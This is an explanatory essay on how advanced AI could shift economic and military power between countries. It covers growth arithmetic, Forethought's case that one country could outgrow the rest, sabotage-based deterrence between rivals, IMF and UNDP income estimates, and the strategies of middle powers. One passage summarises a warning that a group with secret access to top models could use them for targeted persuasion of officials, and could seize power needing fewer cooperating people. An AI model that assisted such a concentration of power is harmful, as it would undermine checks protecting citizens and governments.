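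A country can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. The Netherlands has a small army and no leading AI developer, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Any government that wants those chips has a reason to stay on good terms with the Netherlands.

### How a lead can grow

Suppose two countries have equal economies. One reorganises around AI and grows at 30% a year, while the other grows at 3%. After ten years, the first economy is 13.8 times its original size and the second is 1.34 times, so the first is about ten times as large as the second. No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year for a decade, so this is only an illustration.

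If the population is constant, people in the slower country are still about a third richer than they were, so their income has fallen only relative to the faster country's. The loss is more serious in military terms, because if both governments spend 2% of output on defence, the richer country's defence budget also ends up ten times the poorer one's. The richer country can also outbid the poorer one for chips and scientists.

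Starting late leaves a lasting gap. If the second country grows at 3% for five years and then at 30%, the ratio reaches 3.2 to 1 and stays there, because both economies then grow equally fast. To catch up, the latecomer has to grow faster than the leader, and even at 40% a year it would need almost sixteen years.

Poorer countries have often grown faster than richer ones, for three reasons. They can copy technologies that others spent decades inventing. Trade lets them buy machines they cannot make and sell the goods they can produce cheaply. Foreigners also invest in them when they expect high returns, often because wages are low. AI could make these countries less attractive to investors, since low wages matter less when a factory employs few people.

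### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The obvious route to it is military. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could get there peacefully, just by growing. The argument has five premises:

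1. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, bigger economies grow faster.
2. One country, or a group of allies, produces more than half of the world's output.
3. It can manage without trading with the others.
4. It can stop the others from copying its technology.
5. It is willing to leave the others behind, and they cannot prevent it.

Bigger economies may grow faster because output can buy more AI and robots, which produce more output. Suppose one economy produces 100 and grows at 4% a year, while another produces 50 and grows at 2%, and each growth rate rises in proportion to output. After 20 years, the first produces 500 and the second 83. After 24 years, they produce 2,500 and 96. The first economy is then 26 times as large as the second, up from twice as large, although both follow the same equation. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.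 Slow steps such as building factories and approving products could also limit how long growth accelerates.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow the United States, so the leader's initial size matters. Forethought argues that the American share could rise. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. (A quarter share cannot grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 25:75 to 200:75, which is a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

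No country makes everything it needs, and chips are the clearest example. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of the most advanced chips. Forethought supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leading country would still have the largest economy, and if that economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. But a quick recovery from a sudden break depends on very fast growth afterward, which is hard to take for granted in a country that has just lost access to essential machines.

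The most serious objection is that other countries could copy the technology, and Forethought finds it fairly convincing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made such models easier to reproduce. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop spies and hackers and keep all phones and robots out of foreign laboratories that could take them apart.

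The United States would also have to restrain its own companies. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An American company could instruct workers in a German factory on how to build better robots, and both sides would profit, but the robots would then be in Germany. Competition among AI developers matters as much to countries as it does to firms, because the German factory might keep most of the profit if several developers competed for its business, while a sole supplier might take most of it.

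The last premise is that the leading group would be willing to shut the others out. Suppose 51 of 100 equally rich people trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to start. Forethought considers this a weak safeguard, because a government can stop a group within its country from breaking away, and a shared ideology may hold allies together.

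Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks the most likely version is a group of democracies extending today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim energy and materials in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. The prospects of a country that has merely been slow to adopt AI would depend mainly on whether the leaders still sold to it. If they did, it could still grow quickly, even if it were much poorer than they are.

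### Rivals who would not wait

Forethought leaves military action out of its argument, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes it central. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, so they would have a strong reason to stop it first. They could attack its data centres with malicious software or, in the extreme, with missiles. Each great power would therefore expect sabotage if it tried to gain sole control, and would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

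The analogy is weakest on timing. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows about it and can retaliate, but a rival in an AI race has to act before the other side succeeds, often without knowing how close that is. Software can improve inside a data centre that looks the same from outside. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records and still gave a wide range for how much progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so its government might notice a real breakthrough too late or attack over an imaginary one. Deterrence could still discourage the most open bids for dominance, such as a government building a huge new data centre for that purpose.

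An unprepared country could not make such threats itself. It would benefit if the great powers restrained one another, but it could suffer badly if they did not, because the AI it rents probably runs in the data centres they would attack.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, from September 2026, warns of the same danger. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They argue that checks on power, between states and within them, work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and rivals who feared this might strike first. Within a country, a group with secret access to the best models could use them to target key officials with persuasion.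 Once AI ran much of the government, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

They also argue that governments may have little time to act. If the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to set up, so governments would have to prepare them beforehand. Defence may also be slower than attack. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

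Hinton, Bengio and their coauthors do not treat this outcome as settled, because AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, and technology may spread quickly enough to preserve a balance. They recommend that governments require companies to report how far they have automated AI research, and that they prepare ways to control its pace and rehearse a crisis in war games. Only the few governments with leading developers on their territory can impose most of these measures directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies so that no single government controls them all, which would give other countries a role.

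### Who is prepared

AI computing power is very unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share of the leading chips by ownership at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. Smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

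These figures help show who could cut off the supply, but they don't show who benefits from the chips, because a company in Nairobi can rent a computer in Virginia.

The International Monetary Fund has tried to measure how well countries could use AI if they had it. Its AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and averages scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used it to model each region's income. They assumed that the gain in productivity is proportional to

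preparedness × exposure × access

where exposure is the share of employment in occupations that AI could affect strongly, and access is 1 for a region that can get the technology freely. The United States scores 0.77 on preparedness, China 0.64 and low-income countries 0.35. If exposure and access were the same everywhere, low-income countries would get less than half the American productivity gain. Their exposure is also lower, because more of their people work in farming and manual jobs.

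The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years than without AI, if every region had full access.

| Region | If AI raises productivity a lot | If it raises productivity a little |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
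| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The American gain is twice that of low-income countries, but both are small. Even in the more optimistic case, the ratio between their incomes grows by only about 2.6% in ten years, whereas it grows roughly tenfold in the example of two equal economies. Cerutti and colleagues based their assumptions on studies of generative AI as a useful office tool, so the model describes a world without an explosion. It also leaves out foreign ownership, so it cannot show what happens if companies from one country own the AI and robots in another.

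In another scenario, export restrictions and chip shortages halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in every emerging economy except China. Output in those countries then rises by about one percentage point less on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Lack of preparation and lack of access are therefore similarly damaging, at least in this model.

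The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* says that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But in some high-income economies two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. UNDP estimates that AI could eventually add around two percentage points to annual growth, roughly four times the effect in the IMF's optimistic case for the United States. After twenty years, an economy growing at 5% a year would be about 47% larger than if it had grown at 3%.

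UNDP's title refers to the nineteenth century. According to UNDP, average incomes barely differed between regions in 1800, when nearly every country was poor, but by 1900 people in the industrial powers had far higher incomes and longer lives. UNDP does not consider a repeat inevitable, and recommends investing in internet connections, skills and computing, along with shared standards and open models.

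### What Britain and Meiji Japan suggest

Britain's early lead in industry gave it a large advantage, but it could not keep the technology to itself. It barred skilled workers from emigrating until the 1820s and banned the export of much textile machinery until 1843, yet emigrants and smugglers took the designs abroad. By 1913, the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain. This supports Forethought's doubt about whether a leading country could block copying, especially now that some of the most valuable technology is software.

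Japan started much later. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and foreign powers then made it sign treaties that kept its import tariffs low. The Meiji government, which took power in 1868, hired foreign engineers and teachers, sent students abroad and bought machines and warships. British engineers helped it open its first railway in 1872. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia in a war, and by 1911 it had regained full control of its tariffs. Japan had gained military and bargaining power within about half a century, but its average income was still far below Britain's and took much longer to catch up.

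The comparison is encouraging for latecomers, but Japan already had an active commercial economy, many people who could read, and a government able to carry out large reforms. These were equivalent to the complementary investment a firm needs before it can profit from technology it buys. China, which faced the same foreign powers, lost two wars to Britain and took much longer to industrialise.

The comparison is least useful on speed. An economy growing at about 2% a year, roughly the rate Britain managed, slightly more than doubles in forty years. At 30% a year, it does so in three. If the leaders grew that fast, a country that took as long as Meiji Japan to reorganise would fall too far behind to catch up. But copying can also be much faster now. Japan had to ship locomotives across the world and train people to repair them, whereas anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model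 in a day and use the model itself to get instructions in Japanese.

Late industrialisers also had more control over the technology they imported. A British loom worked in Osaka whether or not the British government approved, but the owner of a closed AI model can cut off a customer's access overnight. A country can keep running an open-weight model it has downloaded, although these models are some months behind the best closed ones. Late industrialisers could also compete through low wages while they learned, and AI may remove that advantage before today's poor countries have used it.

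### What countries without leading developers are doing

The American order that took Fable off the market in June 2026 also showed other governments how dependent they were on American models. The order covered Mythos too, which Anthropic had made available to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks earlier. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a sign that such cutoffs could become more common if models gain stronger military and cyber abilities.

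Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that a country's best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, a few companies hold models that nobody can easily copy, and those companies' governments have the means and the motive to ration access. The researchers call this "Chokepoint World". If the gap stays small, a country can use cheap models, and how well its firms and public services adopt them matters more.

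Bargaining power depends on what each side would lose without a deal. Suppose access to the best AI is worth 10 to a country, and the only supplier has little need for the country's money. The supplier can demand concessions worth almost 10. If the country can use an open-weight model worth 7 instead, it would give up no more than 3. If it also controls something the supplier would miss, such as a rare mineral, it can demand concessions of its own.

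This is why Winter-Levy and colleagues favour finding a chokepoint in the supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every future. That is hard to do quickly, as Taiwan's strength in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s. Other governments are building their own models, pooling resources, promoting adoption or betting on new technical approaches, but many have made no serious move. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated national computing power.

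The United Arab Emirates has invested in data centres. According to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026), the Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster, Stargate UAE, inside a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The first 200 megawatts should start operating this year. But OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster using Nvidia's chips, and all three companies are American. The project gives the Emirates some bargaining power, because American companies will want to keep the cluster, but it does not make the country independent of Washington.

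Spring Fu, of an AI university in Abu Dhabi, told the newspaper that people are harder to get than chips. A government can buy computing power fairly quickly, but that capacity will sit idle without staff who can use it and officials who can judge what they are buying.

Kazakhstan, with about 21 million people, has tried to work with both leading powers. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that its AI minister joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, in June. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Both sides have reason to court the country, which has critical minerals and cheap electricity. It has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion for a "data centre valley" involving Nvidia, and Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in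 2025.

That position may not last, because it depends on both the United States and China being willing to supply the same customer. The US State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively taking part in rival initiatives. If Washington enforces this, Kazakhstan may have to choose between the most advanced chips and China's cheaper, more open models.

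Other countries are trying to act together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement by 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, that called for measures to control frontier models. Canada, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates signed it, but Britain did not. The statement is not binding, and its signatories have very different governments and interests. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can together keep a meaningful choice of technology, even though none can match the United States or China alone. They would have more influence if they coordinated their use of what they control, such as chipmaking equipment, minerals, electricity and access to their markets.

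Many low-income countries have little of this to bargain with. Open-weight models offer these countries some protection against a cut-off if they have the electricity, internet connections and trained people to use them. The IMF's index also measures these resources, which would be useful even if AI progress slowed. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, better preparation narrows the income gap with rich countries but does not close it.
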